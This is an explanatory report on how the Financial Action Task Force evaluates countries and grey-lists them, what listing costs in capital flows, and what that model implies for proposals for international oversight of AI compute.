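# FATF peer evaluation and grey-listing, and what they imply for international compute oversight

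## What the Financial Action Task Force is and why its rules reach most countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets the standards most governments follow to combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has a secretariat in Paris, about forty members and no founding treaty. More than 200 countries and territories have nonetheless committed to its standards and let officials from other countries grade their compliance. The FATF can put a country that does badly on a public list, which foreign banks and investors consider when deciding where to do business.

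Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through banks, companies or property until they look like lawful income. A drug trafficker might deposit cash in several accounts, send the money abroad through a company that does no real business, and bring it back disguised as profit from a house sale.

The FATF standards require countries to have laws and controls against money laundering and terrorist financing. These measures are known as AML/CFT, for anti-money-laundering and countering the financing of terrorism. A country must first make it a crime to launder money or fund terrorists. Its banks must find out who their customers are and who really owns the companies they deal with, and must report transactions that look suspicious. A national office, the financial intelligence unit, receives and analyses these reports, along with others from casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious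 metals and lawyers. Much of the daily work therefore falls on private firms and their customers, which is one reason why arguments about the FATF are so often about cost.

### From a drugs task force to a global network

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 because they were worried about drug money. The United Nations had estimated the worldwide proceeds of drug trafficking at $300 billion in 1987. Some countries had laws for pursuing this money, but many had none. According to *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, the proceeds would vanish into the financial system as soon as they crossed a border. The G7 asked the new group to study how launderers worked, review what governments had already done and set out what they still needed to do.

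The FATF began with sixteen members: the G7 countries, the European Commission, and eight others with relevant experience, among them Switzerland, Luxembourg and Australia. Within a year they had agreed on 40 Recommendations, and in 1991 they began to monitor one another's progress in carrying them out. Countries commit to putting these standards, which have been revised several times and still number 40, into their own law and practice. Governments later widened the FATF's aims beyond drug money to terrorism and weapons proliferation. The FATF was formally temporary for three decades, and its members kept renewing its mandate until ministers made it open-ended in April 2019.

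The FATF's membership has stayed small. The member list that accompanies its *Ministerial Declarations* has 38 jurisdictions, including Russia, whose membership the FATF suspended in February 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council belong as organisations. Most members are rich countries. *The participation of low and middle-income countries* (Maslen 2023), a briefing for the anti-corruption group Transparency International and its partner U4, reports that a candidate must be "strategically important", which in practice means having a large population, a large economy or a developed banking sector.

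Members make their decisions in the plenary, which normally meets every February, June and October. There they adopt the standards, discuss the evaluations of individual countries and decide which countries go on the public lists. Maslen points out that because the plenary works by consensus, each member has a veto in practice.

Countries outside the FATF take part through nine FATF-style regional bodies. Eight of them cover the Asia-Pacific, the Caribbean, Latin America, Eurasia, the Middle East and North Africa, and three parts of sub-Saharan Africa (west, central, and east and south). The ninth, a Council of Europe committee called MONEYVAL, covers much of Europe outside the FATF. Each body endorses the Recommendations, evaluates its members by the FATF's method and publishes the results. The FATF and these bodies together included 205 jurisdictions in 2019.

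A country that belongs only to a regional body has far less say over the rules than a full member of the FATF. The regional bodies are associate members, which attend the plenary and join working groups, but only full members take part in the consensus that decides. Under the FATF's principles, standard-setting relies equally on input from associate and full members. Maslen found little public information on how this works in practice, since the FATF holds many meetings behind closed doors and seldom publishes detailed records of its plenaries.

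The FATF has taken some steps to involve these countries more. It reported that Jamaica and Nigeria took part in the June 2026 plenary as guests in their own right, and that a new Global Strategy Group had brought the chairs of the regional bodies together for the first time (FATF, 2026). The group has only an advisory role.

### Rules without a treaty

The FATF has no founding treaty, although international bodies that bind states usually do. De Vido (2015) explains in *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, a legal commentary on the mandate, that the body was created by a short paragraph on drugs in the G7's economic declaration. Under paragraph 48, the mandate is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", and the FATF's Recommendations are also non-binding.

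The open-ended mandate of 2019 removed the FATF's expiry date, but governments still treat their commitments to it as political rather than legal. In April 2026, EU member states authorised the European Commission to sign the latest declaration by FATF ministers. The Council of the European Union's notice of that decision, *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026), classed the declaration as a "non-binding instrument". A government that ignores a Recommendation breaks no treaty by doing so, but it may still break international law, because the United Nations Security Council has separately made some of the same demands binding, including that states criminalise the financing of terrorism.

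Three things take the place of legal force. The first is public political commitment. Under the 2012 mandate, members undertook to implement the Recommendations and undergo peer review, and ministers have repeated the promise since. The ministers of the FATF (2024) promised to hold to account any member that failed to implement the standards, and in the *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026) they committed themselves to lead by example.

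Peer review backs up the promise to follow the FATF standards. In a mutual evaluation, assessors from other countries grade a country against the standards, and the FATF or the regional body publishes the report. A government can ignore a signed declaration more easily than a published report that grades its laws one by one. De Vido judges that this system has a concrete effect on the laws members pass, whatever the formal status of the standards.

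In 2015, a year of terrorist attacks in Paris and many other cities, the FATF examined whether the laws of nearly 200 jurisdictions properly criminalised terrorist financing and allowed the authorities to freeze terrorists' assets. By the FATF's count, 96 countries then passed new legislation to fix the gaps. That is a remarkable number for a body without legal powers, though some of those governments would probably have legislated that year anyway. The count also doesn't show how much terrorist money the laws stopped.

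The FATF can put pressure on countries that fall short of its standards by listing them publicly. The grey list names "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", which have agreed an action plan with the FATF. The black list names high-risk countries against which the FATF calls for enhanced checks or countermeasures. Grey-listing carries no formal sanction, but it signals to banks that business with the country may be riskier, and Maslen notes that investors may move their money elsewhere. The pressure on a government therefore comes largely from the decisions of private firms abroad. The lists change from one plenary to the next. In October 2026, four countries came off the grey list and Vietnam received a warning over slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's Reuters report *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

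These parts form a cycle. The plenary adopts a standard, and assessors evaluate a country against it, rating both its laws and how well they work. A country with poor ratings has a year to fix the problems. If it does not, the plenary may put it on the grey list, and the government then works through an action plan, usually by passing the missing laws and showing that it applies them. The country leaves the list once a visiting team has confirmed the reforms. Meanwhile, the FATF studies how criminals have adapted and what countries have learned, and the plenary revises the standard, as it did in 2018 when it brought crypto-assets under the rules. Assessors then evaluate countries against the revised standard.

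### The complaint and the defence

Critics object that this cycle rewards governments for adding or tightening rules but gives no comparable reward for removing rules that aren't worth their cost. A government can improve its grade, or get off the grey list, by passing a law that the standards require. If it repeals such a law because the law costs banks and their customers more than it saves anyone, its grade may well fall. On this view, assessors check whether a country meets the standard, but nobody in the process is responsible for checking whether meeting it was worth the money. Even a small country with a handful of banks and little organised crime needs a financial intelligence unit, trained supervisors and customer checks, and it may have to take the staff from work that its citizens need more.

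Much of the published criticism that Maslen surveyed starts with who writes the rules. Some critics argue that richer countries still largely set the agenda, and there are reports that the standards disproportionately burden smaller economies. Maslen cites Ghoshray, who argued in 2015 that unequal bargaining power shapes the FATF's guidance even where the guidance is flexible on paper. Maslen warns that the literature is thin. Because the plenaries are closed, outsiders cannot tell how often poorer countries have asked for lighter rules or what answer they got.

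Defenders of outside pressure argue that one country's weak rules harm others. The FATF says that in 1989 no country could fight money laundering on its own, and defenders think the same reasoning still applies. Launderers can send their money wherever checks are weakest. Banks there earn fees on it, while most of the addicts, fraud victims and bereaved families live elsewhere. A government that weighs only domestic costs and benefits will therefore regulate too little, even if it assesses them honestly. For defenders, AML/CFT rules can be justified even if they cost a country more than they return, because they exist largely to protect people abroad.

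The FATF also disputes that it disregards local conditions. Its ministers call the risk-based approach the cornerstone of the standards. Under this approach, countries and banks should identify their own risks and concentrate their effort there, which leaves them some room to do less where the risk is low. The plenary has also sometimes loosened a rule, most recently in June 2026, when it amended Recommendation 6 so that sanctions would not block humanitarian aid. Pressure may not fully explain the standards' reach. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, note that many states outside the FATF's full membership adopt its standards because they see them as in their own interest.

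The argument from harm abroad justifies pressure on a country whose lax controls hurt its neighbours. It does not show that each of the 40 Recommendations prevents enough harm to justify its cost in every one of 200 jurisdictions, including those that launderers hardly use. A critic can accept everything the defenders say about cross-border crime and still ask for evidence on this point.

### Why the FATF comes up in debates about AI

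Since 2023 the same argument has also been relevant to the oversight of AI. Several researchers want international oversight of advanced AI, and compute looks like a practical place to apply it. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) name algorithms, data and compute as the three essential inputs to AI. They suggest that compute may be the easiest to control across borders, partly because only one actor can hold a given chip at a time, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Ho and colleagues add that a few countries hold most of the cloud-computing industry and the chip supply chain.

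The FATF appeals to these researchers because it deals with a similar problem, in which private firms do risky work across borders and lax rules in one country can hurt people in another. Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify countries, not companies, and they cite the FATF as a model alongside the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. National regulators would still deal with the firms, which should ease the fear of states with leading AI laboratories that foreign inspectors might take their secrets. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, prefers finance to nuclear arms control as the analogy, since nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities, while private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure. Wagman, a former chair of the FATF's risk group, credits the FATF with changing behaviour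 at scale without decades of treaty ratification. This is an insider's judgement that governments and banks acted differently, and it does not address whether the change was worthwhile. A compute oversight body modelled on the FATF could inherit its one-directional pressure as well as its reach. No such body exists yet, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)*, a survey of the technical means of enforcement, places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

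## How a mutual evaluation grades a country

A mutual evaluation begins when the country and the FATF's secretariat agree a timetable, at least 18 months before the plenary debates the result. The plenary sets the order of evaluations mainly by the date of each country's last one, aiming for a gap of five to eleven years. It also considers the country's risk and the size of its economy and financial sector.

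The FATF (2024) sets out the steps for evaluations and follow-up in its procedures. Under the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*, regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank should use the same or similar procedures. The FATF (2022) wrote the procedures for its current, fifth round of evaluations and has amended them since, most recently in June 2026. The dates and thresholds below come from the October 2024 text.

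### The submission, the assessors and the visit

The country makes its first submission seven months before the assessors visit. It fills in a questionnaire on its laws and institutions and explains where it thinks its main risks lie. Throughout the evaluation, the country bears the burden of proving that its laws match the standards and that its system works. Meanwhile, the secretariat asks other governments what the country is like to work with, for example whether it answers requests for evidence. The country sees their replies and can respond.

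When a country has been evaluated before, assessors re-examine its compliance with a Recommendation only if the country has changed the relevant laws or institutions since its last report, the FATF has changed the standard, or they find something that casts doubt on the old grade. For the rest of the 40 Recommendations, the secretariat carries over the earlier analysis.

The team usually has five or six assessors with expertise in law, finance and law enforcement. Most are officials on loan from FATF members. All must have passed a training course, and the secretariat tries to find people who know the country's type of legal system and the language of the evaluation. They sign a confidentiality agreement and declare conflicts of interest. Every FATF member must supply a share of the people for this work, and any member that has not supplied enough by June 2031 will have to pay a charge.

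Before grading the country, the assessors write a short scoping note listing the areas that deserve more attention, given the country's risks, and those that deserve less. The country comments on the note, but the assessors decide what it says. The note later guides how heavily they weigh each shortcoming. A gap in the rules for a sector that launderers hardly use should lower the grades less than the same gap in the rules for the main banks. The assessors still cover every sector during the visit, however low its risk.

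The assessors do most of the legal grading from their desks. They send the country a first analysis of its laws five months before the visit and a second, with provisional grades, three months before. The country also sends its evidence on effectiveness in advance, so the team can spend most of the visit on how the system works in practice.

A visit takes 13 to 16 working days, nine or ten of them spent in meetings with officials, banks and other private firms. Assessors can ask to meet a firm without officials present, a sensible precaution because those officials might include the firm's regulator. The team agrees on provisional ratings in the last few days and gives the government a written summary of its main findings at the closing meeting.

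### The two scales

Assessors grade a country's technical compliance, which is whether its laws and institutions match each of the 40 Recommendations. They divide each Recommendation into criteria and decide whether the country meets each one fully, mostly, partly or not at all. For Recommendation 10, on customer checks, one criterion is a legal ban on anonymous bank accounts. They then grade the country on the whole Recommendation as compliant if it has no shortcomings, largely compliant if they are minor, partially compliant if they are moderate and non-compliant if they are major.

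Assessors base these grades mostly on legal texts. A law, regulation or other measure counts only if it is in force by the end of the visit. Assessors can mention a bill before parliament, but it does not improve the grade, so a government with an evaluation coming up has a good reason to pass its legislation quickly.

Assessors grade a country's effectiveness on a separate scale, across 11 Immediate Outcomes. These include how well the government understands its risks, whether it prosecutes launderers and recovers their assets, and whether it stops terrorists from raising money. The grade for each outcome is high if the country needs only minor improvements, substantial if it needs moderate ones, moderate if it needs major ones, and low if it needs fundamental ones.

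For these outcomes, the team accepts statistics, case studies and other results that the system has produced by the end of the visit, along with what it hears in meetings. There is no fixed number of convictions that earns a pass. Assessors have to decide whether 20 laundering prosecutions is a lot or a little given how much crime the country has, so the effectiveness grades depend far more on judgement than the legal ones do. A country with few prosecutions because it has few launderers must persuade the team of that, since the same figures could come from a police force that isn't looking.

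The two scales often measure different things. A government that copies a good law from a neighbour but never uses it would do well on the first scale and badly on the second.

### From draft to published report

At least 29 weeks pass between the end of the visit and the plenary debate. The assessors take about five weeks to write a first draft, with ratings, and the country has four weeks to answer it. A second draft then goes to the country and to three outside reviewers from countries other than the assessors' own. The reviewers check whether the analysis supports the ratings and whether the FATF has treated similar cases differently. They can't change the draft, but the assessors must respond to their substantive comments.

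The country and the assessment team then meet in person to settle what disagreements they can. Six weeks before the plenary, the report goes to all members and regional bodies, and a working group narrows the remaining disputes to about five issues, seven at most. The plenary usually spends three or four hours on a country. It can change the report only by consensus, so a government that wants a better grade must persuade the whole plenary. The adopted report belongs to the FATF, which can overrule its own assessors.

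Delegations then have two weeks to object that the report contains a serious error or is inconsistent with how the FATF has treated other countries. If none objects, the FATF normally publishes the report within six weeks of adoption. The report should be no more than 100 pages, with a legal annex of up to 60.

### The scores that lead to referral

A country with good enough grades goes into regular follow-up and reports on its own progress after three years. Enhanced follow-up is stricter, with experts from other countries checking the progress. The plenary places a country in enhanced follow-up if it has five partially compliant grades, one non-compliant grade, six outcomes graded moderate or one graded low. A partially compliant grade on any of six core Recommendations is also enough. These require a country to criminalise money laundering (3) and terrorist financing (5), freeze terrorists'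 assets (6), and make banks check their customers (10), keep records (11) and report suspicious transactions (20).

Countries with the worst reports go to the International Co-operation Review Group, which examines candidates for the public lists. Meeting any one of four numerical triggers is enough for referral. The table applies the triggers to Arvia, an invented country. On technical compliance, Arvia is compliant with 10 Recommendations, largely compliant with 17, partially compliant with 11 and non-compliant with two. Two of the partially compliant grades are on core Recommendations, those for customer checks and suspicious transactions. Arvia's effectiveness is substantial on two outcomes, moderate on seven and low on two.

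| Trigger for referral | Arvia's score | Does Arvia meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more Recommendations at partially compliant or non-compliant | 13 | No |
| Three or more of the six core Recommendations at partially compliant or non-compliant | 2 | No |
| Nine or more outcomes at moderate or low, including at least two at low | 9, including 2 at low | Yes |
| Six or more outcomes at low | 2 | No |

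Arvia therefore goes to the review group because of its effectiveness alone. If the assessors had judged its asset recovery slightly better, as moderate instead of low, it would still have nine weak outcomes but only one low grade. No trigger would then apply, and Arvia would go into enhanced follow-up instead. So whether a country goes to the review group can depend on one judgement by five or six people, or on one argument at the plenary.

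A country can also be referred to the group without meeting any of these triggers. Any delegation can nominate a country that it thinks poses a serious risk or repeatedly fails to cooperate, and the group automatically reviews any country that refuses to take part in the system or to publish its report. Referral does not always lead to listing, because the country still has its year to fix the problems. The group gives priority to FATF members, rich countries and those with large financial sectors.

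It now takes 15 weak technical grades to send a country to the group, down from 20 in the fourth round. The trigger for the six core Recommendations and both effectiveness triggers have not changed. The thresholds for enhanced follow-up fell more sharply. A country used to enter it with eight weak technical grades or four low outcomes, but now a single non-compliant grade or a single low outcome is enough. A country can therefore face closer supervision than it did ten years ago even if its laws and police are the same.

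### What the current round changed

The FATF completed a three-year strategic review in 2022, aiming to make evaluations "more timely, risk-based and results-oriented". The first reports of the fifth round appeared in December 2025. Dalip (2022), a lawyer and consultant, noted in *AMLi Guest Writer on the potential impact of FATF's revised methodology* that the new method puts more emphasis on effectiveness and on each country's risks. It also grades financial institutions separately from other businesses, so good results for a country's banks can no longer offset poor results for its estate agents and lawyers in a single grade.

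The round will also be shorter. Earlier rounds lasted ten years on average, according to the FATF (2022), and this one should take six. A government that does badly will therefore have much less time before evaluators review its whole system again.

Each report comes with a roadmap of Key Recommended Actions, the changes the assessors consider most important. They can attach actions to any outcome rated moderate or low, normally no more than two or three for each. They can also add one for a core Recommendation that falls short. Arvia, with nine weak outcomes, could expect as many as 27 actions, and perhaps more if its weaknesses on the core Recommendations were unrelated to those outcomes. The FATF's president sends the roadmap to the responsible minister in a letter, and the country's chief delegate gets a copy of the letter every year until follow-up ends.

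Countries normally have three years to address these actions fully or largely. They must also raise every Recommendation rated partially compliant or non-compliant to at least largely compliant, and meet any standard the FATF has revised in the meantime. If an FATF member misses the deadline, the plenary first sends a high-level mission to meet ministers. If that doesn't work, it issues a public statement, and it may eventually consider suspending the country's membership. Countries that the review group is actively examining have shorter deadlines.

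Because evaluations emphasize effectiveness, a country can no longer rely on having good laws on paper. It may be able to raise its grades by using those laws better, without passing new ones. This partly answers critics who complain of ever more regulation, but better use generally requires more inspectors, investigations and trained prosecutors, which also cost money.

### Whether the grading is lopsided

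Suppose Arvia's government finds that its rules on estate agents cost house buyers far more than they save anyone, and repeals them before the assessors arrive. The grading would not take the house buyers' savings into account. Arvia's grade on the Recommendation that covers estate agents might fall from largely to partially compliant, which would give it 14 weak technical grades. A second repeal of the same kind would bring the total to 15, enough for referral on technical grounds as well.

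The procedures largely support this criticism. Assessors never estimate what a country's rules cost banks, customers or taxpayers. The outside reviewers check that the recommended actions are "sensible, relevant, measurable and achievable", but an action can meet all four criteria without being worth its cost. The stated aims of the process include encouraging "the implementation of higher standards" but not finding rules that a country could do without.

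The follow-up rules also favour more regulation. A government can apply for a better technical grade only if its laws, institutions or operations have changed since the report, or the FATF has changed the standard. It can't apply on the grounds that its existing, cheaper arrangement works. If a country significantly weakens its compliance between evaluations, for which the FATF gives the example of repealing important parts of the legal framework, the plenary can demand a new report on the subject. Any delegation can also nominate a country for active review because it has backtracked, but not because it regulates too much.

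The pressure is limited, however, because compliant is the highest technical grade. A government can't improve its technical grades by exceeding the standards, and it can repeal the extra measures without losing marks. It also has some room to slip below the top grade, because none of the referral triggers distinguishes compliant from largely compliant. Arvia could drop from compliant to largely compliant on ten Recommendations and be no closer to referral, though a large enough retreat might still draw questions. But each time the standards are revised, even a country that had full marks on the old version may have to do more to keep them.

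In some areas, a country can also lose marks for being too strict, or can at least do less without losing any. Recommendation 1 contains the risk-based approach, and assessors look at whether governments use their risk assessments to justify simpler checks. Recommendation 8 requires measures on charities to be proportionate, and the FATF has strengthened this requirement in recent amendments. Excessive reporting may also hurt a country indirectly. If banks send thousands of worthless reports to protect themselves, the financial intelligence unit may miss the useful ones, which could lower the country's effectiveness grade for using financial intelligence.

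The clearest exception is the June 2026 amendment to Recommendation 6, which obliges countries to apply the humanitarian exemptions in United Nations sanctions, according to New Kerala's *FATF Updates Anti-Terror Sanctions to Protect Humanitarian Aid Flow* (2026). A country could now lose marks on one of the six core Recommendations for a sanctions law so harsh that it blocks food aid, so the FATF can evidently write criteria that penalise excess.

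These exceptions protect particular groups, such as aid recipients, charities and low-risk customers. They don't require evaluators to consider whether a country's rules as a whole are worth what they cost, and a country that achieved the same results for half the money would get no better a grade. Most of the grading is therefore lopsided, as critics say, up to the level that the standards set. Defenders can reply that an evaluation only checks whether countries have kept a promise, and that the time to argue about cost is when the FATF writes the standards. That is fair only if somebody does count the costs at that stage.

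### How far the ratings can be trusted

A lopsided evaluation could still accurately measure what it sets out to measure. Anyone can check the legal grades by comparing the report with the country's laws. The effectiveness grades are harder to verify because nobody knows how much money criminals launder in a country, before or after a reform. In *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018), Levi, Reuter and Halliday found very little evaluation in the social science sense of determining how far a policy achieves its goals.

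In *Anti-money laundering effectiveness: assessing outcomes or ticking boxes?* (2018), Ronald Pol, a specialist in anti-money-laundering policy, objected to the outcomes themselves, arguing that much of what the FATF calls an outcome is really an activity or its immediate product. The number of launderers a country convicts, for instance, shows how active its prosecutors are but not whether drug dealers find it any harder to spend their money. If Pol is right, a country's rating can rise from moderate to substantial without any reduction in crime.

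Another worry is whether ratings are consistent between countries. The most direct test would be to have two teams grade the same country independently, but the FATF's procedures provide for only one. The outside reviewers read a draft that already contains the team's ratings, which makes them less likely to arrive at very different ones. The assessed country also comments on every draft. This helps to catch mistakes, but it favours governments with enough skilled officials to argue each point, which small countries may not have.

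The FATF relies mainly on quality controls to treat each country fairly and consistently. Its *Handout 5th Round Procedures* calls an evaluation complex and time-consuming, and stresses the right experts and respect for deadlines as ways to achieve this. All assessors use the same method and are supported by the same secretariat, which knows how earlier plenaries decided similar cases. Delegations have a last chance to stop a bad report during the objection period after its adoption. At least two parties other than the assessed country must raise the same specific concern, and it must be serious enough to threaten the credibility of the FATF's "brand".

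These controls probably make reports more consistent, which matters to a country that wants the same treatment as its neighbour. But the reviewers compare a report with the standards and with earlier FATF decisions, not with any independent measure of crime. If the method gives too much credit for activity, the reviewers will help apply that error consistently across countries.

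## How grey-listing makes a bad grade costly

In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 countries and territories that it called non-cooperative, including the Bahamas, Liechtenstein, Israel, the Philippines and Russia. FATF members had been grading one another for most of a decade, but many of the places that worried them were non-members that had made them no commitments. The FATF chose the 15 using 25 criteria for rules and practices that helped money launderers. In 2001 it added eight more, including Egypt, Hungary and Nigeria.

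Four of the original 15 countries came off the list within a year, and the last country, Myanmar, left in October 2006. The FATF counted this as a success, but it had listed the countries without fully evaluating each one, which caused political trouble. According to the listing dates for 2000 to 2017 in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), six of the 23 countries were back on a list by 2014: Indonesia, Myanmar, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines and Ukraine. By then the standards also covered terrorist financing, so the laws that had got a country off the first list were not always enough to keep it off the next.

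Today's grey list dates from February 2010. Under new procedures, the FATF tied listing to the results of mutual evaluations and asked each government to agree to a plan for fixing its problems. Until 2016 the FATF also published an intermediate list, often called the dark-grey list, of countries that had not agreed to a plan or were too slow in carrying it out. Since then it has published only the grey and black lists.

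### From referral to removal

During the year of observation after a referral, the government works with the FATF or its regional body on the worst problems. Foreign banks can already read the evaluation report, but the country is not yet on any list. If serious problems remain at the end of the year, officials negotiate an action plan that sets out what the country still has to do and by when. The government must commit to the plan at a high political level. Once the plenary adopts the plan, the country goes on the grey list.

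The commitment is less voluntary than it sounds. Kida and Paetzold explain that a country that won't agree to a plan, or won't make the political commitment, goes on the black list instead, which is much worse than the grey list.

A listed country reports on its progress, and after each of the year's three plenaries the FATF publishes a short statement of what the country still has to do. The FATF can extend the deadlines. When the plenary thinks a country has substantially completed its plan, a team visits to check, and a later plenary removes the country from the list if the team is satisfied. Countries listed between 2010 and 2020 stayed on the list for a median of about three and a half years.

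Monaco spent 28 months on the grey list, from June 2024 to 30 October 2026. The FATF judged in June 2026 that Monaco had substantially completed its plan. *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* (Brodie, 2026) reports that the improvements the FATF praised were mostly changes in how the system worked. Monaco cooperated better with other countries in tracing criminal assets, punished firms more heavily for breaches, gave its financial intelligence unit and courts more resources, and tried harder to seize suspect property. It must still work with MONEYVAL, its regional body, to keep these gains.

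The same plenary put Vietnam "on notice" for slow reform, as Ghosh and Strohecker reported. Vietnam had already been on the grey list from October 2010 to February 2014, before its current stay. Such a warning matters because the FATF can move a country that makes too little progress to the black list, though it seldom does. It blacklisted Myanmar in October 2022, after the country failed to carry out its plan, but asked other governments only for enhanced checks on Myanmar, whereas it has called for full countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

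### Enforcement by banks and investors

The FATF asks banks to do very little about a grey-listed country. Since October 2019 it has stated explicitly that it does not call for enhanced checks on business with these countries, such as extra questions about where a customer's money comes from. In October 2022 it added that its standards do not provide for de-risking, in which banks end or refuse business with whole classes of customers or countries instead of managing the risk of each. It only encourages governments to take the listing into account when they analyse risk.

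Many banks and investors nevertheless do more. Julia Morse, a political scientist and former FBI analyst, gives the best-known explanation in *The Bankers' Blacklist*, where she calls this "unofficial market enforcement". Her explanation begins with bank regulators, which fined banks almost $2 billion in 2021 for failing to find out who their customers were. Banks must look harder at riskier customers, but they have to work out for themselves which ones those are. A customer's country is one of the easiest things to check, and the FATF's list is public, comes from a recognised process and is easy to add to a bank's risk model.

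Customers in a listed country then face more questions, slower payments and higher charges. Some foreign banks decide the business isn't worth the trouble and leave. Local banks and their customers bear much of the burden, and the local banking association often becomes the main lobby for reform. Morse points out that banks rarely ask their governments for stricter regulation. In the Philippines, remittance firms also pressed for new laws because transfers had become more expensive.

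*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper by Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) for the Inter-American Development Bank, describes how this might work inside a bank. Compliance software sorts countries into risk categories, which many banks update only when the FATF publishes its decisions. After a country is grey-listed, a payment that would have gone through automatically the week before may wait until an employee reviews it. The foreign bank can afford this check for a large, regular customer. But for a small bank in a poor country that sends a few payments a month, checking can cost the foreign bank more than it earns from the relationship.

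The European Union has turned part of this reaction into law. It usually adds grey-listed countries to its own list of high-risk countries, and its banks must then apply the enhanced checks that the FATF says it isn't asking for. The EU exempts its own members, so when Bulgaria and Monaco left the grey list on the same day, only Monaco was still on the EU's list. Brodie notes that the European Commission must decide separately whether to remove Monaco.

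### The evidence from terrorist-financing laws

Morse's main evidence that the list changes what governments do concerns laws against financing terrorism. By her count, about 20 countries had strong laws in 2009, and more than 100 had them about six years later. In 2009, none of the countries the FATF would later list had a strong law, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. Morse estimates that once the listing began, a listed country was eight times as likely as an unlisted one to adopt a strong law, and that almost all listed countries had one after five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, were slower to adopt one than many listed countries.

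This is strong evidence that listing leads to legislation, especially since the listed countries had shown so little interest in it before, but weaker evidence of why. A country usually had to pass such a law to get off the list, so any government that wanted to leave would pass one, whether it was worried about capital, its reputation or its relations with Washington. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) attributes the change to banks that moved money away from listed countries. She found that governments complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most to the economy. This is consistent with pressure from banks, but governments of such countries may also pay more attention to financial regulation anyway.

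The evidence from her individual cases is mixed. Foreign bank lending to the Philippines hardly changed when the country first went on the grey list, and fell steeply only later, when the FATF threatened a worse listing. Lending to Turkey also fell while it was listed, but as a FATF member Turkey was facing suspension too, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the listing caused.

### What a listing costs

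The most quoted figure for the cost of grey-listing comes from Kida and Paetzold, who found that capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP around the time of listing. Capital inflows are the money that foreigners put into a country's companies, shares, bonds and banks. People sometimes misread the figure as a 7.6% fall in GDP itself. Kida and Paetzold measured inflows each quarter as a share of that quarter's GDP. A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion produces about $25 billion in a quarter, so its inflows would be about $1.9 billion lower than otherwise in such a quarter. The fall was spread fairly evenly over direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans.

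The estimate compares each country's inflows in the quarters around its listing with its inflows at other times, using data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging economies, 28 of which the FATF had listed. Many other things also move capital, including American interest rates, commodity prices and a country's credit rating, so the study started with more than 2,800 possible control variables and used a statistical technique called lasso to select the ones that mattered. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 10.5%.

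The estimate is 7.6% when the window covers three quarters on either side of the listing, but 4.8% when it covers only one. The paper remarks that 7.6% "seems large". A fall of that size would put an ordinary grey-listing among the worse quarterly falls that emerging economies suffered in the global financial crisis. Residents of listed countries also sent less money abroad. In the paper's simpler before-and-after comparison, these outflows fell by about 3% of GDP, which would offset around half of the drop in inflows.

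Lagarda and Verastegui have since produced much smaller estimates. They used data from 2000 to 2024 on 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed at some point, and found that bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. More money also left the countries, the opposite of what the IMF paper had found. Combining inflows and outflows, they put the annual effect at about 1% of GDP. This also measures capital flows, so the loss of income and jobs could be larger or smaller.

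Their paper also reports that bank inflows dropped by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies but only 0.9% in advanced ones, and that countries that traded more lost more. When a country left the list, it recovered only 40 to 70% of what it had lost. The paper suggests this is because a foreign bank can close an account quickly but must spend time and money to reopen it.

Payment data show a similar pattern. Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016), whose work Kida and Paetzold summarise, counted messages sent between 2004 and 2014 on SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. Listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments from the rest of the world, while the number they sent did not consistently change. This fits with foreign banks becoming more careful. But the study counted payments rather than measuring their value, and losing a few large transfers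 would matter more than losing many small ones.

Some countries have suffered far more than these averages suggest. A bank with no branch in New York or London relies on correspondent banks there to hold accounts and make payments for it. Morse describes Caribbean countries where four or five international banks once did business and only one remains, and says Vanuatu and Nauru for a time had no foreign bank willing to serve them. She blames the list only in part, since stricter rules on bank capital and the general cost of customer checks also drove banks away. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of listing from these other causes.

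Grey-listing may affect public money as well as private money. Lagarda and Verastegui cite evidence that countries receive less development aid and less in loans from international lenders while they are listed. In data for 177 countries, aid stayed lower after a country was removed from the list. But donors may cut aid to a country because of the same misgovernment that put it on the list, and a stricter comparison found no clear effect on World Bank aid.

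### Why the estimates disagree

Kida and Paetzold review several older studies that found little or no effect: Kudrle (2009) on tax havens, Farias and de Almeida (2014) on Latin America and the Caribbean, and Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016) on bank flows. They also report that Morse (2019) found a large fall in bank lending. The table lists these alongside the newer results.

| Study | Countries and period | What it measured | Result |
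|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Share of offshore banking | Little systematic effect |
| Farias and de Almeida | 36, of which 7 listed, 2000–2006 | Foreign direct investment | Lower by 0.3–0.4% of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126, of which 29 listed, 2000–2015 | Bank flows | Larger outflows, no clear effect on inflows |
| Collin and colleagues | Countries using SWIFT, 2004–2014 | Number of payments received | 7–10% fewer |
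| Morse (2019) | 39, of which 10 listed, 2010–2015 | Lending by foreign banks | 15–16% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81, of which 28 listed, 2000–2017 | All capital inflows | Lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
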